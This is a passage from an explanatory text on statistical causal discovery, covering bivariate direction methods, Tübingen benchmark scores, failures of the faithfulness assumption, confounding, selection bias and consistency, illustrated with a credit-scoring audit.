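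For example, suppose X and Y both run from 0 to 1 and the curve relating them consists of two straight pieces. Its slope is 1/2 until X reaches 0.5, where Y is 0.25, and 3/2 from there on. If X is spread evenly, the flatter piece puts half of the Y values in the lowest quarter of Y's range. If X causes Y, the shape of the curve explains this crowding, but if Y were the cause, it would be a coincidence that its values are crowded where the function from Y to X is steepest.

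IGCI measures this by averaging the logarithm of the slope over the data. Here the average is (ln 0.5 + ln 1.5)/2, or about −0.14, and a negative average means X → Y. In the reverse direction the average is +0.14. Without noise, the rule is equivalent to comparing how evenly the two variables' values are spread, as measured by entropy, and calling the less even one the effect.

IGCI can give the wrong direction in the same example if the distribution of X changes. If 90% of the values of X lie in the upper half, on the steep piece, the average becomes 0.1 × ln 0.5 + 0.9 × ln 1.5, or about +0.30. IGCI then returns Y → X, though the mechanism is unchanged. On a straight line, the average is zero and IGCI can't determine a direction.

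The analyst also has to decide what counts as "even". They can rescale both variables to run from 0 to 1 and compare them with a uniform distribution, or give them equal variance and compare them with a normal one. In *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference*, switching between these options raises IGCI's accuracy from 20% to 100% on the same simulated pairs. When Mooij and colleagues standardised real variables and added noise with a standard deviation of a billionth, the accuracy of the two original versions of IGCI, with the uniform reference, fell to chance. Rounding in the recorded values explains part of this sensitivity, but they could not explain all of it.

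RECI (regression error based causal inference) also puts both variables on a common scale, then picks the direction in which regression has the smaller squared error. Its assumption is close to IGCI's. If Y has a little noise in the example with two slopes, predicting X from Y turns an error in Y into an error in X that is twice as large on the flat piece and two-thirds as large on the steep piece. If X is spread evenly, the mean squared error is about (4 + 4/9)/2 ≈ 2.2 times what it is when we predict Y from X, so RECI correctly picks X as the cause. With 90% of the cases on the steep piece, the factor is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.8, so RECI wrongly picks Y, for the same reason as IGCI.

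*One Ruler* (Stienstra, 2026) reports that two small choices in applying RECI reduce its accuracy to chance on real data. One is to use a very flexible regression, which fits both directions about equally well. The other is to rescale the variables to equal variance instead of equal range. The working paper is preliminary, and its single author had an AI coding agent carry out the experiments.

Other methods compare description lengths. If the mechanism is unrelated to the distribution of the cause, the shortest description of the data should give the cause first and then the effect in terms of the cause. The ideal measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, but no algorithm can compute it. SLOPE, one method of this type, fits regression functions in both directions and compares the number of bits needed to encode the functions and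 the remaining errors.

Stienstra uses an ordinary file compressor, bz2, as a cruder stand-in. The method rounds each variable to 256 levels, sorts the rows by X, and compresses the differences between successive values of Y. It then repeats this with X and Y swapped, and corrects for how compressible each variable is by itself. If Y is a smooth function of X plus some noise, sorting by X puts similar values of Y together, so the compressed file is short.

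Stienstra preregistered a test of this reasoning, and the method failed. Neither direction should have an advantage on noise-free, reversible functions, so accuracy should be about 50%. It averaged 27.6%, with 78% for one S-shaped function and 0% for a cubic. The rounding grid interacts with the curve and creates a difference between the directions that is unrelated to causation. Stienstra therefore calls the method an empirical heuristic. Methods like these then have to be judged mostly by how often they are right on real pairs.

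### Scores on the Tübingen pairs

The standard test is the Tübingen collection of real cause–effect pairs. Mooij and colleagues describe a version with 100 pairs, such as altitude and temperature or the age and weight of abalone, drawn from 37 datasets. The collection has since grown to 108 pairs. The compilers decided the true directions from background knowledge. Because several pairs may come from one dataset, they usually weight the pairs so that each dataset counts once.

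On the 95 pairs with one-dimensional variables, the original additive noise method was right 63 ± 10% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Mooij and colleagues compared 37 methods, so one of them could easily have done well by luck. After correcting for this, they estimated that an accuracy of 65% would be significant only with about 120 independent pairs, but they had the equivalent of 37 independent pairs. They concluded that the evidence was encouraging but that the field needed more test data before more methods.

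Many more methods followed. Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025) reran nine of them in *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*. Stienstra reran several on 100 or 102 pairs, required an answer for each pair, and allowed no tuning on the benchmark. In *FoundCause*, Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) tested a neural network of the same name against other methods on 102 pairs. FoundCause has about 139 million parameters, and its developers at Amazon trained it on artificial datasets whose causal graphs they knew. It receives only the numbers, unlike a language model asked about the variables by name.

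The table gives the percentage of pairs each method oriented correctly. The figures from Mooij, Stienstra and Blöbaum are weighted.

| Method | Mooij and colleagues | Brogueira and Figueiredo | Stienstra | Blöbaum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiNGAM | – | 49.2 | – | 49.8 |
| Additive noise | 63 | 39.7 | – | – |
| IGCI | varies widely | 65.1 | 66.1 | – |
| RECI | – | 70.2 | 70.7 | 63.7 |
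| SLOPE | – | 71.5 | 77.2 | – |
| bz2 compression | – | – | 74.7 | – |
| FoundCause | – | – | – | 68.4 |

The same method's accuracy can evidently vary with how it is implemented and configured. The additive noise method scores 63% in one set of results and 39.7% in another. Brogueira and Figueiredo had replaced its independence test with a faster one, which may account for much of the gap. In Stienstra's run, IGCI scores 66.1% with the uniform reference distribution and 54.5% with the normal one.

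In two tests, LiNGAM did no better than chance at identifying which of two variables was the cause. In Blöbaum and colleagues' test, DirectLiNGAM oriented 50 of the 102 pairs correctly, or 49.0%, with each pair counted equally. Prakash and colleagues found that LiNGAM was correct for 44 of 100 pairs, and for 21 of the 34 that looked roughly linear. One of the 34 records the speed of a ball at two points along a track. The earlier speed causes the later one, but LiNGAM returned the opposite direction. Its bootstrap confidence also did not reliably indicate whether it was right. For 57 of the 100 pairs, at least 90% of the resamples agreed on a direction, but that direction was wrong for 28 of those 57 pairs.

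Without weights, FoundCause gets 78 of the 102 pairs right (76.5%), the best result in its comparison by a wide margin. With weights, it drops to 68.4%, slightly below two specialised pairwise methods, SLOPPY at 69.8% and HECI at 68.9%. The weighted figure is the better guide to a new dataset, because some pairs describe the same abalone, and getting several of those right is little more evidence than getting one right. Differences of a point or two mean little in any case, since Stienstra's 95% interval for the compressor runs from 63.2% to 84.7%.

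Stienstra mainly examines why published scores are often higher than these. The usual figure for SLOPE is 82.4%. When Stienstra rescored SLOPE's original stored results and required an answer for every pair, the score was 77.2%. Leaving out the two pairs for which SLOPE gave no answer raised it to 81.7%. Two pairs can make that much difference because a pair that is alone in its dataset carries about 1/37 of the total weight.

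The 77.5% figure often quoted for RECI seems to be a copying error. Stienstra could not find it in the original paper, where the nearest number belongs to a different method on simulated data. RECI's developers reported about 70.7%, but they had chosen among regression functions and data splits based on the results. With the type of function fixed in advance, Stienstra puts RECI at about 63–65%. This agrees with the 63.7% that Blöbaum, the first author of the original RECI paper, and colleagues obtained with a cubic polynomial. The agreement is reassuring because Stienstra's estimate comes from a single-author working paper.

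Stienstra's compressor is right on 88.4% of pairs in the half where its score is most decisive, and an auditor might well prefer a method that answers only then. But a method's accuracy on the pairs it answers is not comparable with another method's accuracy on all of them. Papers also differ in which pairs they include. *Residual-Based Causal Discovery via Pretrained In-Context Quantile Regression* (2026) uses 99, after excluding those with a yes-or-no variable. *Nonlinear Causal Discovery through a Sequential Edge Orientation Approach* (2025) uses 98 and reports 54.1% and 66.3% for two versions of the same test. The pairs this test left undecided tended to be strongly linear, which gives a method that relies on curvature little evidence of direction.

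Some of the success may come from quirks of the collection. *Bivariate Causal Discovery Using Rate-Distortion MDL* (2026) reports that the causes in the collection, such as age in whole years, are more often discrete than the effects. Comparing the complexity of the two variables, without using the relationship between them, gives an AUROC of 73%. AUROC measures how well a score ranks the pairs, and guessing would give 50%. Similarly, one of Mooij and colleagues' best versions of IGCI used only the ratio of each variable's standard deviation to its range, and it did no better than chance on simulated pairs. Such rules could be useful if causes in general tend to be coarser or more evenly spread than effects. But the pattern could also be an accident of which datasets people collected, in which case an auditor should not expect it to hold for loan records.

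Simulated pairs avoid the shortage of data, but whoever writes the simulation chooses the functions and the noise. In Brogueira and Figueiredo's tests, IGCI is right on 92.3% of the pairs in one simulated collection and 44.7% in another.

### Pairs where neither variable is the cause

In every Tübingen pair, one variable is known to cause the other, but an analyst with a new dataset cannot assume this. The two variables may have a common cause, each may affect the other, or the way the records were selected may have created the association. Mooij and colleagues exclude all three possibilities at the outset, and say they do not claim that their methods can distinguish a causal pair from a confounded one. One of their examples is the correlation across countries between the number of breeding storks and the number of human births, which land area may well explain. A method that always picks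 a direction would have to conclude that one of these numbers affects the other, even if land area explains both.

Hidden common causes can greatly reduce the share of arrows that are right. Suppose an auditor has 100 correlated pairs. In 50 of them one variable causes the other, and in the other 50 a hidden common cause accounts for the whole correlation. A method that draws an arrow for every pair and is right on 70% of causal pairs would return 35 correct arrows, 15 reversed ones and 50 between variables that don't cause each other. It would score 70% on a benchmark meant to contain only causal pairs, but only 35% of its arrows would be right in the auditor's data. The benchmark may also contain a few pairs with no causal link, since Prakash and colleagues note that nobody established its directions by intervention and that some pairs may have hidden confounders.

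A hidden common cause is less of a problem when one variable also causes the other. Mooij and colleagues simulated pairs with a confounder that typically affected X and Y about as strongly as X affected Y, and the HSIC-based additive noise methods still did reasonably well. *Graph Dirichlet Energy for Fitting-Free Bivariate Causal Inference* reports that RESIT finds the correct direction for 78% of the simulated pairs without a confounder and 82% of those with one. So these methods can find the direction of an effect despite confounding. But every simulated pair contains an effect, so these simulations don't test whether the methods can tell if there is one.

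Stienstra simulated 500 pairs in which X caused Y and 500 in which a hidden variable caused both and neither caused the other. The compressor's median score was about six times larger for the causal pairs (0.082 against 0.013), and 96% of the quarter of pairs with the largest scores were causal. A small score could therefore be a sign of a common cause. SLOPE's confidence was not useful in this way, since it was if anything slightly higher for the confounded pairs. However, this was one simulation with one way of generating the data, and the compressor also responds to things other than causation, so it would be risky to treat a large score on real data as evidence against a common cause.

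Additional variables do not make hidden common causes easy to find either. FoundCause gives a separate probability that two variables share a hidden common cause. Blöbaum and colleagues tested this by removing 15% of the variables from each of 14 benchmark datasets and checking which pairs of the remaining variables the model flagged. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are correct with the share of pairs with a hidden common cause that are found. A perfect score is 1. FoundCause scored 0.087 and FCI 0.064. The comparison is a little unfair to FCI, which by design does not use its double-headed arrow to mark a hidden common cause when one of the two variables also causes the other. Without those pairs, the scores were still only 0.158 and 0.075.

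The hypothetical lender has a more basic problem, because marital status and full-time work are both yes-or-no variables. Their joint distribution consists of four proportions that add up to 1, and either causal direction can reproduce any such set. There is also no curve to fit and no slope for IGCI to average. Variables with more categories have more structure, but the methods may respond to the wrong part of it. Stienstra tested artificial pairs of categorical variables, with the categories coded as numbers. In half of the pairs, several values of the cause led to the same effect, and in the other half, one value of the cause could lead to several effects. The compressor got every pair of the first kind right and every pair of the second kind wrong, and SLOPE did the reverse. The compressor was picking whichever variable made the other easier to determine, and SLOPE whichever made it harder.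 That depends on how the categories happen to map onto one another, not on which variable is the cause.

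## What must be assumed, and what happens when an assumption is false?

Spirtes and colleagues proved that PC is correct if faithfulness holds and there are no hidden common causes or loops. If one of these assumptions is false, PC can return a wrong graph even with unlimited data and perfect tests, and the output often looks no different from a correct one. But for a given failure, we can work out which wrong graph PC will return.

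### Effects that cancel

Suppose an auditor has three variables for each applicant: a protected group, a credit record and the score a model assigns. Each has variance 1, and the true relationships are

$$\text{record} = 0.5\,\text{group} + \varepsilon_1, \qquad \text{score} = 0.6\,\text{record} - 0.3\,\text{group} + \varepsilon_2$$

Group affects the score through the record, by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and directly, by −0.3. The two effects cancel, so the correlation between group and score is 0. The correlation between group and record is 0.5, and the correlation between record and score is 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.45.

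PC first tests for independence without conditioning on any variables. It finds that group and score are independent, deletes the edge between them and stores the empty set as their separating set. Since record is not in that set, PC draws group → record ← score. This graph omits the direct effect of group on score and reverses the arrow between record and score. Anyone relying on it would predict that improving an applicant's record leaves the score unchanged, when it raises the score.

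The graph correctly shows that group has no overall effect on the score, and a demographic parity check would give the same result. The mistake matters if the auditor wants to know whether the model treats people with the same record alike, because their scores differ by group.

Further independence tests would not expose the error. The false graph implies that group and score are dependent given the record, and they are, with a partial correlation of −0.29. GES would choose the same graph because it fits the data as well as the true one and has one fewer edge. FCI would return group o→ record ←o score, in which the arrowhead from score to record wrongly rules out any effect of the record on the score.

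We know that the model computes the score from the record, so the arrow must run from record to score. But a simple chain, group → record → score, would give group and score a correlation of 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225, and their correlation in the data is 0. If there are no hidden common causes, only a direct effect of group on score can explain the difference.

Spirtes and colleagues discuss a table with the same structure, which Edward Simpson made up in 1951. Among 52 imaginary patients, treatment raises survival from 57% to 62% in men and from 40% to 44% in women. Yet overall survival is 50% with or without treatment, because most of the treated patients are women, who have the lower survival rate. The only graph faithful to these proportions is treatment → sex ← survival. No reader would accept that surviving an illness affects a patient's sex, but the same mistake could easily go unnoticed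 with less familiar variables.

### Is exact cancellation a coincidence?

The usual defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence. If a and b are the effects along the indirect path and c is the direct effect, cancellation requires c = −ab. The values that satisfy this equation form a surface in three-dimensional space, and a surface has no volume. Spirtes and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear models, the coefficient values that produce extra zero partial correlations have Lebesgue measure zero. If the coefficients were drawn from any smooth distribution, the chance of an exact cancellation would be zero.

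The theorem doesn't show that real coefficients are drawn this way. Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, recounts a counterexample from the philosopher Daniel Steel. City planners want to improve the roads but expect drivers to speed on them, so they hire just enough extra police to keep traffic deaths where they were. If they succeed, the road improvements affect deaths but are uncorrelated with them, because the planners chose the number of police to offset the effect.

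Developers who train a model to satisfy demographic parity do much the same. If the groups differ in their records and the model uses the record, the average scores can be equal only if something else offsets the difference. The −0.3 in the example could be such an adjustment. So the measure-zero argument is weak when a developer has already tried to equalise outcomes, and an auditor will meet many such cases.

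### Systems that regulate themselves

Cancellation is also routine in control systems. If a thermostat adjusts a heater to offset every change in outdoor temperature, the room temperature varies only slightly, from causes the thermostat doesn't correct for, such as the number of people present. Outdoor temperature and heater output are then strongly correlated, but neither is correlated with room temperature. PC returns an edge between outdoor temperature and heater output and leaves room temperature unconnected, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the heater does not warm the room.

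Kennaway (2020), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems violate faithfulness robustly and occur throughout the life and social sciences. *Beyond Correlation*, a preprint, makes the same point about biological regulation, including hormones. The philosopher Holly Andersen used this point against the measure-zero argument in 2013. She writes that parameter values in such systems are "disproportionately likely to be centered around the balanced values" (quoted in *When Dependence Disappears*).

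Weinberger thinks cancelling paths are the wrong picture of these systems. His example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, spinning weights swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down again. A brief extra load affects the speed now, and the speed now affects the speed a moment later, so a chain of arrows leads from the load to the speed a hundred steps on. By then, the load and the speed are no longer correlated, even though no one has tuned two coefficients against each other. A damped pendulum also returns to rest after a push, for a wide range of lengths and weights, so the measure-zero argument does not apply.

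The direction of an arrow can depend on the time scale too. In the short run, the governor's engine speed determines the angle of the arms that hold the weights. In the long run, the workload determines how much steam the engine needs, which determines the angle, which determines the speed. The correct arrow would therefore run from speed to angle for measurements taken every second, and from angle to speed for measurements taken every hour.

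Weinberger concludes that these violations are widespread but mostly harmless. A brief load does not affect the engine's speed an hour later, so a causal graph of long-run behavior should omit the arrow from load to speed. This seems right for temporary disturbances. The argument is less useful for predicting what would happen without the thermostat, because heating and room temperature are also uncorrelated in the long-run data.

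### Violations that leave a trace

Faithfulness can fail even when no causal paths cancel out. Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, adapt an example from Pearl in which two people toss fair coins. A bell rings with probability 0.2 if the coins match and 0.8 if they differ. Whatever either coin shows, the bell rings half the time, so each coin is independent of the bell. The coins are also independent of each other, so PC deletes all three edges and stops. It never tests whether the first coin and the bell are independent given the second coin. They are dependent, so that test would have revealed the mistake.

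Deterministic relations, which are common in automated decisions, cause similar problems. Suppose a lender converts each credit score into a risk band, and loan officers decide by looking only at the band. The true graph is score → band → decision. Given the band, the score is independent of the decision, so PC correctly deletes the edge between them. But given the score, the band cannot vary, so it is trivially independent of the decision, and PC deletes that edge too. The resulting graph shows no causes of the decision. This error is easy to spot because the decision is correlated with both variables, which is why Weinberger calls deterministic failures the least worrying kind.

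Zhang and Spirtes assumed the Markov condition and worked out which failures of faithfulness are detectable from the data. They call a failure detectable if no graph is faithful to the distribution, as with the coins and the bell, and undetectable if the distribution is unfaithful to the true graph but faithful to another, as with group, record and score.

In one medical example, birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis through a blood-clotting chemical and lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is also a risk factor. Suppose the two effects cancel exactly and all four variables are in the data. Pills and thrombosis are then independent without conditioning, and PC's output wrongly shows thrombosis as a cause of pregnancy. Pills and thrombosis are also independent given both the chemical and pregnancy. Pregnancy is therefore in one separating set but not the other, which is impossible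 under faithfulness. Conservative PC checks for such conflicts and leaves the affected arrows undecided.

If nobody measured the chemical, the path through it becomes a direct arrow from pills to thrombosis. Pills, pregnancy and thrombosis are then all linked to one another, and the conflict disappears. Zhang and Spirtes prove that, if the Markov condition holds and no arrow in the true graph is superfluous, every undetectable failure involves a triangle like this. Measuring a variable along a path can therefore make an undetectable failure detectable. This gives an auditor who suspects that group affects a score through postcode another reason to include postcode.

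### Hidden common causes

Hidden variables can also add arrows that should not be there. Suppose that group has no direct effect on the score this time, but that an unrecorded skill affects both the record and the score:

$$\text{record} = 0.5\,\text{group} + 0.6\,\text{skill} + \varepsilon_1, \qquad \text{score} = 0.4\,\text{record} + 0.5\,\text{skill} + \varepsilon_2$$

Group and skill are independent, and every variable has variance 1. If skill were in the data, PC would find that group and score are independent given record and skill. Without skill, no conditioning set makes group and score independent. The record is a collider between group and skill, so conditioning on it makes the two dependent. Among people with the same record, those whose group raised their record tend to have less skill, and so get lower scores.

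PC therefore keeps the edge between group and score. If the auditor adds that group comes first and the score last, the edge becomes an arrow from group to score. The correlations are 0.5 for group and record, 0.7 for record and score, and 0.2 for group and score. A regression of score on both other variables puts the direct effect of group at

$$\frac{0.2 - 0.5 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.5^2} = -0.2$$

The true value is 0. An auditor would report direct discrimination by group where none exists, and more data would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

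With the same time order, FCI returns group o→ record, record o→ score and group o→ score. These edges are all correct, because they need not represent direct effects. For the same reason, they do not show whether there was a direct effect, which is what the auditor asked.

### Records of approved applicants only

Selection can create an association between traits that are independent in the population. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan, and half of each group has a strong credit history. A lender sets a higher bar for group B:

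| | Approval rate, strong history | Approval rate, weak history | Share of approved with strong history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 40% | 400 of 600 (67%) |
| Group B | 60% | 10% | 300 of 350 (86%) |

An auditor who receives only the 950 approved records finds that group and credit history are associated. PC keeps an edge between them, and since a credit history can't change anyone's group, the auditor would probably read it as group → history. But group and credit history were not associated among the applicants. The lender's discrimination produced the association, which looks like an advantage of group B in the approved records.

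The opposite can also happen. If the lender approved 40% of strong and 20% of weak applicants from group B, half of group A's rates, then 67% of approved applicants in both groups would have a strong history, and the association would vanish despite blatant discrimination. With only these two variables, FCI would return an edge with a circle at both ends in the first case and no edge in the second. Neither output would be wrong about selection, but neither would alert the auditor to it. The approval variable would not help, since it has the same value in every record.

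### Loops, mixtures and coarse variables

A DAG cannot contain a loop, but a credit record affects whether someone gets a loan, and the loan then affects the record. With dated measurements, an analyst can avoid the problem by treating this year's record and next year's as separate variables. A single snapshot of a system in equilibrium is harder to interpret. Suppose record and lending affect each other linearly, illness directly affects only the record, and a branch's leniency directly affects only lending. Illness and leniency are independent, but every other pair of variables stays dependent whatever the analyst conditions on. PC draws arrows from both illness and leniency to both record and lending, and it leaves the edge between record and lending undirected. The arrows from illness to lending and from leniency to record are false, because those effects are indirect.

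Mixing populations can produce false edges in much the same way as a hidden common cause. Spirtes and colleagues quote a 1903 example by the statistician Udny Yule, in which a trait that is not inherited occurs in half of fathers and sons but a tenth of mothers and daughters. In the combined records of fathers with sons and mothers with daughters, 43% of the children of parents with the trait have it, compared with 30% of children overall. Controlling for sex removes the association. Time can play the same role. Bread prices in England and the sea level in Venice have both risen, so they are correlated across years.

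Differences between people in how strongly a cause affects them are less of a problem. Spirtes and colleagues prove that letting the coefficients of a linear model vary independently of everything else doesn't change which partial correlations are zero. This result assumes that the graph's arrows stand for average effects. If an effect averages out to zero, its arrow can be lost. *When Dependence Disappears* describes a predator that suppresses its prey's growth in one ecological phase and increases it in another. If the system spends equal time in each phase, predator numbers and prey growth may look almost unrelated in the pooled data.

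When a variable is measured too coarsely, adjusting for it can leave associations that a finer measurement would explain. Suppose a cue ball strikes two other balls. Even when we know the collision happened, whether one ball goes into a pocket is informative about whether the other does, so PC would keep an edge between the two outcomes. Spirtes and colleagues point out that the outcomes would be independent given the cue ball's exact momentum. Similarly, if a model uses an applicant's income, adjusting only for whether the applicant has a job can leave associations that income would explain.

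### What the data can test

An independence test can count against some of these assumptions, but it cannot confirm any of them.

| Assumption | What can count against it | What can escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Markov condition | Independences that a proposed graph implies and the data lack | Any failure, if the graph links every pair of variables and so implies no independences |
| Faithfulness | Independences that no single graph can match | Exact cancellation in a triangle |
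| Causal sufficiency | A double-headed arrow in FCI's output | Hidden causes of variables that are all linked to one another |
| No selection | A comparison with records of everyone who applied | Selection on a variable that the dataset leaves out |
| No loops | Repeated measurements of the same people | A loop in a snapshot, which can look like extra arrows |

Most of these checks need variables or records that the original dataset may not contain. They also depend on one another. For example, Zhang and Spirtes' results on detecting unfaithfulness assume the Markov condition and causal sufficiency, so a conflict in the tests could equally come from a hidden variable.

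### Discovered or put in?

Philosophers and statisticians have argued since the 1990s about whether these assumptions are reasonable enough to justify the word "discovery". The philosopher Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman reviewed the book by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines in *The Grand Leap* (1996). They granted that the algorithms were computationally impressive, but wrote that the algorithms' advocates had "no real success stories to report" and had solved a problem very different from inferring causes from imperfect data.

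*Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search* (1997) is the response from the book's three authors. The book had already stated its axioms and defended them at length. The book's best argument for the Markov condition is that experiments need it too. An association between treatment and recovery in a randomised trial calls for a causal explanation, and the trial would show nothing if associations could arise without any causal connection.

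Another defence appeals to simplicity. When some graph is faithful to the distribution, it has fewer edges than any unfaithful graph that fits equally well, so preferring it is an ordinary use of Occam's razor. Zhang and Spirtes, who themselves defend faithfulness, point out that simplicity may justify choosing the faithful graph if there is one, but gives no reason to think that there is one. They also describe a defence from common practice. Statisticians who drop a variable from a regression because its coefficient is near zero, the defence goes, already rely on something like faithfulness. Zhang and Spirtes reply that common practice alone does not justify an assumption. In a later paper, *The three faces of faithfulness* (2016), they call faithfulness the most controversial assumption in the framework.

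Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, summed up the critics' case as "no causes in, no causes out". On this view, the algorithm finds independences, and the causal conclusions come from the premises connecting independences to causes. The defenders can accept much of this. Glymour has written that his group's theory came to incorporate some of the sensibilities of a 1979 essay by Cartwright. The two sides still disagree about how much one general premise can justify. Faithfulness can replace many assumptions about particular arrows, but in the cancelling example it also leads PC to conclude wrongly that the record does not cause the score.

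The statistician Philip Dawid makes a more basic objection in *Beware of the DAG!* (2010), arguing that drawing causal conclusions from independences needs more, and more explicit, justification than it usually gets. If a DAG is used only to list independences, its arrows have no causal meaning. Reading them causally adds a claim about what stays the same when somebody intervenes. Dawid prefers to state that claim separately, with an extra variable that records whether a value arose naturally or someone set it.

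Spirtes and colleagues use a similar device, adding an imagined smoking ban to a graph in which drinking affects both smoking and cancer. To predict the ban's effect on cancer, one must assume that non-smokers with the same drinking habits have the same risk whether they chose not to smoke or the ban stopped them. Records from before the ban include nobody it stopped from smoking, so they cannot be used to test this assumption. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, finds Dawid's framework compatible with causal graphs in many respects. Both approaches seem to need the assumption, though it seems to appear in different places.

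The replies did not satisfy the critics. Freedman and Humphreys (1999), in *Are there algorithms that discover causal structure?*, called the claims for the algorithms "premature at best", and *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021), a survey of newer machine-learning methods, still refers readers to Freedman and Humphreys and to Dawid for reasons to be sceptical. Freedman and Humphreys also objected that the theorems have no implications for samples of any realistic size. The measure-zero argument does not answer this objection. Under a smooth distribution of coefficients, exact cancellation has probability zero, but near-cancellation has positive probability, and the two may be indistinguishable in a finite sample.

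## Does more data make the discovered graph reliable?

With enough data, PC returns the correct CPDAG for any one system that satisfies its assumptions. The amount of data needed depends on how strong the effects are, which the analyst usually doesn't know. No sample size is enough for every system, and in samples of ordinary size, PC can easily return a wrong graph even when no effects cancel.

In a chain A → B → C of normally distributed variables where each link has a correlation of 0.3, A and C have a correlation of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With 200 records and α = 0.05, Fisher's z test misses this correlation in about three samples out of four. When that happens, PC deletes the edge between A and C and stores the empty set as their separating set. PC nearly always keeps the other two edges, because a correlation of 0.3 is easy to detect with 200 records. B is not in the stored set, so PC draws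 A → B ← C.

The arrow from A to B is right by luck, and the arrow between B and C is reversed. If the test had detected the correlation of 0.09, PC would have tested A and C given B and normally found them independent. It would then have returned A – B – C with no arrowheads, which is the correct output. Missing the correlation therefore led PC to add arrowheads that the data don't justify. Someone who wanted to change C would conclude from the reversed arrow that changing B is useless, although B is the only direct cause of C.

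More data solves the problem for this particular chain. With 1,600 records the test misses the correlation in about 5% of samples, and with 10,000 it almost never does.

### One system or all of them

Statisticians distinguish two senses in which a method can be reliable in large samples. Let P be a distribution that is faithful to some graph, and let n be the number of records. A method is pointwise consistent if

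$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \Pr\nolimits_P(\text{wrong answer from } n \text{ records}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } P$$

and uniformly consistent if

$$\lim_{n \to \infty}\ \sup_P\ \Pr\nolimits_P(\text{wrong answer from } n \text{ records}) = 0$$

The supremum, sup, is the worst-case error rate. Under pointwise consistency, the sample size needed to kethe error rate below 5% can differ between systems and may be arbitrarily large. Under uniform consistency, a single sample size keeps the error rate below 5% for every system.

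PC is pointwise consistent if the analyst lowers α gradually as the sample grows. At a fixed α of 0.05, the test of A and C given B would still wrongly find dependence in 5% of samples, however large.

But PC is not uniformly consistent. If the chain's link from B to C stays at 0.3 but the link from A to B weakens to 0.03, PC still detects the weak link almost every time with 20,000 records. The correlation between A and C is now only 0.009, though, and the test misses it in about three samples out of four, as before. When it does, PC reverses B → C, even though that link is as strong as it was in the first chain. With two million records, the same thing happens if the link from A to B is 0.003. There is a chain like this for every sample size, so no sample size limits the error for all chains.

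James Robins and colleagues proved in 2003 that this is not just a weakness of PC. Zhang and Spirtes (2003), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, explain the result using a graph of the same shape as the earlier example with X → Z ← Y and Z → W. This is a favourable case, because PC can orient every edge if the data are unlimited. Suppose we want to test whether the effect of Z on W has some particular value other than zero. Under the Markov condition and faithfulness alone, no informative test of this is uniformly consistent. ("Informative" excludes a test that always returns "no conclusion", which would never be wrong.)

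The proof relies on pairs of distributions that are almost identical but come from different graphs. If the arrows from X and Y into Z are very weak, a system where Z strongly affects W can produce nearly the same distribution as one where W affects Z and Z has no effect on W. Any finite sample could plausibly have come from either. The proof does not count mistakes about small effects, so the result does not depend on trivial errors.

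Zhang and Spirtes point out that Fisher's z test is uniformly consistent for normally distributed data. An analyst can therefore bound the error in each correlation and still have no bound on the error in the graph. The problem arises when PC treats a correlation too small to detect as zero and draws arrows on that basis.

### Strong faithfulness

One way to get a guarantee is to assume that the troublesome correlations don't exist. Zhang and Spirtes call a normal distribution λ-strong-faithful to a graph if, for every pair of variables a and b and every conditioning set C,

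$$a \text{ and } b \text{ are not d-separated given } C \iff |\rho_{ab \cdot C}| > \lambda$$

The condition requires every partial correlation to be either zero because the graph implies it or larger than λ in absolute value, where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, this is ordinary faithfulness. The chain with two links of 0.3 satisfies the condition for any λ below 0.09. For any λ above zero, PC's procedure is uniformly consistent among the distributions that meet the condition.

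The size of λ determines how much data the analyst needs. At α = 0.05, a single test needs about 1,300 records to detect a correlation of 0.1 in 95% of samples, 130,000 for a correlation of 0.01, and 13 million for 0.001. An analyst with a few thousand records therefore has to assume that the condition holds with a λ of nearly 0.1.

*Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) calculates how often strong faithfulness fails. The coefficients that produce exact cancellation lie on surfaces with no volume, but strong faithfulness also excludes the region close to those surfaces, which does have volume. This region can be large because there are many surfaces and they curve. Ten variables have 45 pairs, each with 256 possible conditioning sets, which makes 11,520 partial correlations. Strong faithfulness fails if even one of these is non-zero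 but too small.

The simulations used 10,000 random graphs for each setting, with linear systems whose noise had variance 1 and whose coefficients were drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. For graphs of ten variables averaging two neighbours each, the share of systems that violated strong faithfulness was nearly 1 at λ = 0.1, about 0.9 at λ = 0.01 and about 0.7 at λ = 0.001. So even with millions of records, most of these sparse systems would contain a dependence that a test could easily miss. The share of violations was higher for denser graphs and for graphs with more variables.

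Weak arrows are part of the reason. In a tree, effects along different paths cannot cancel, because only one path connects any two variables. But if each arrow's coefficient is drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, its absolute value is below λ with probability λ. A tree with p variables has p − 1 arrows, so the chance that at least one is this weak is $1 - (1-\lambda)^{p-1}$. For ten variables and λ = 0.1, that is 61%.

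Additional paths make things much worse, because effects along different paths can nearly cancel. Uhler and colleagues proved lower bounds for three shapes of graph. For ten variables, their formulas give these minimum shares of systems that violate the condition:

| Shape of the graph | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 61% | 9% | 0.9% |
| Ring, with two paths between any two variables | 99% | 37% | 4.5% |
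| One cause, eight mediators, one effect | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 64% |

The last shape could well occur in an audit, for example when an applicant's protected group affects eight of their characteristics and a model computes a score from all eight.

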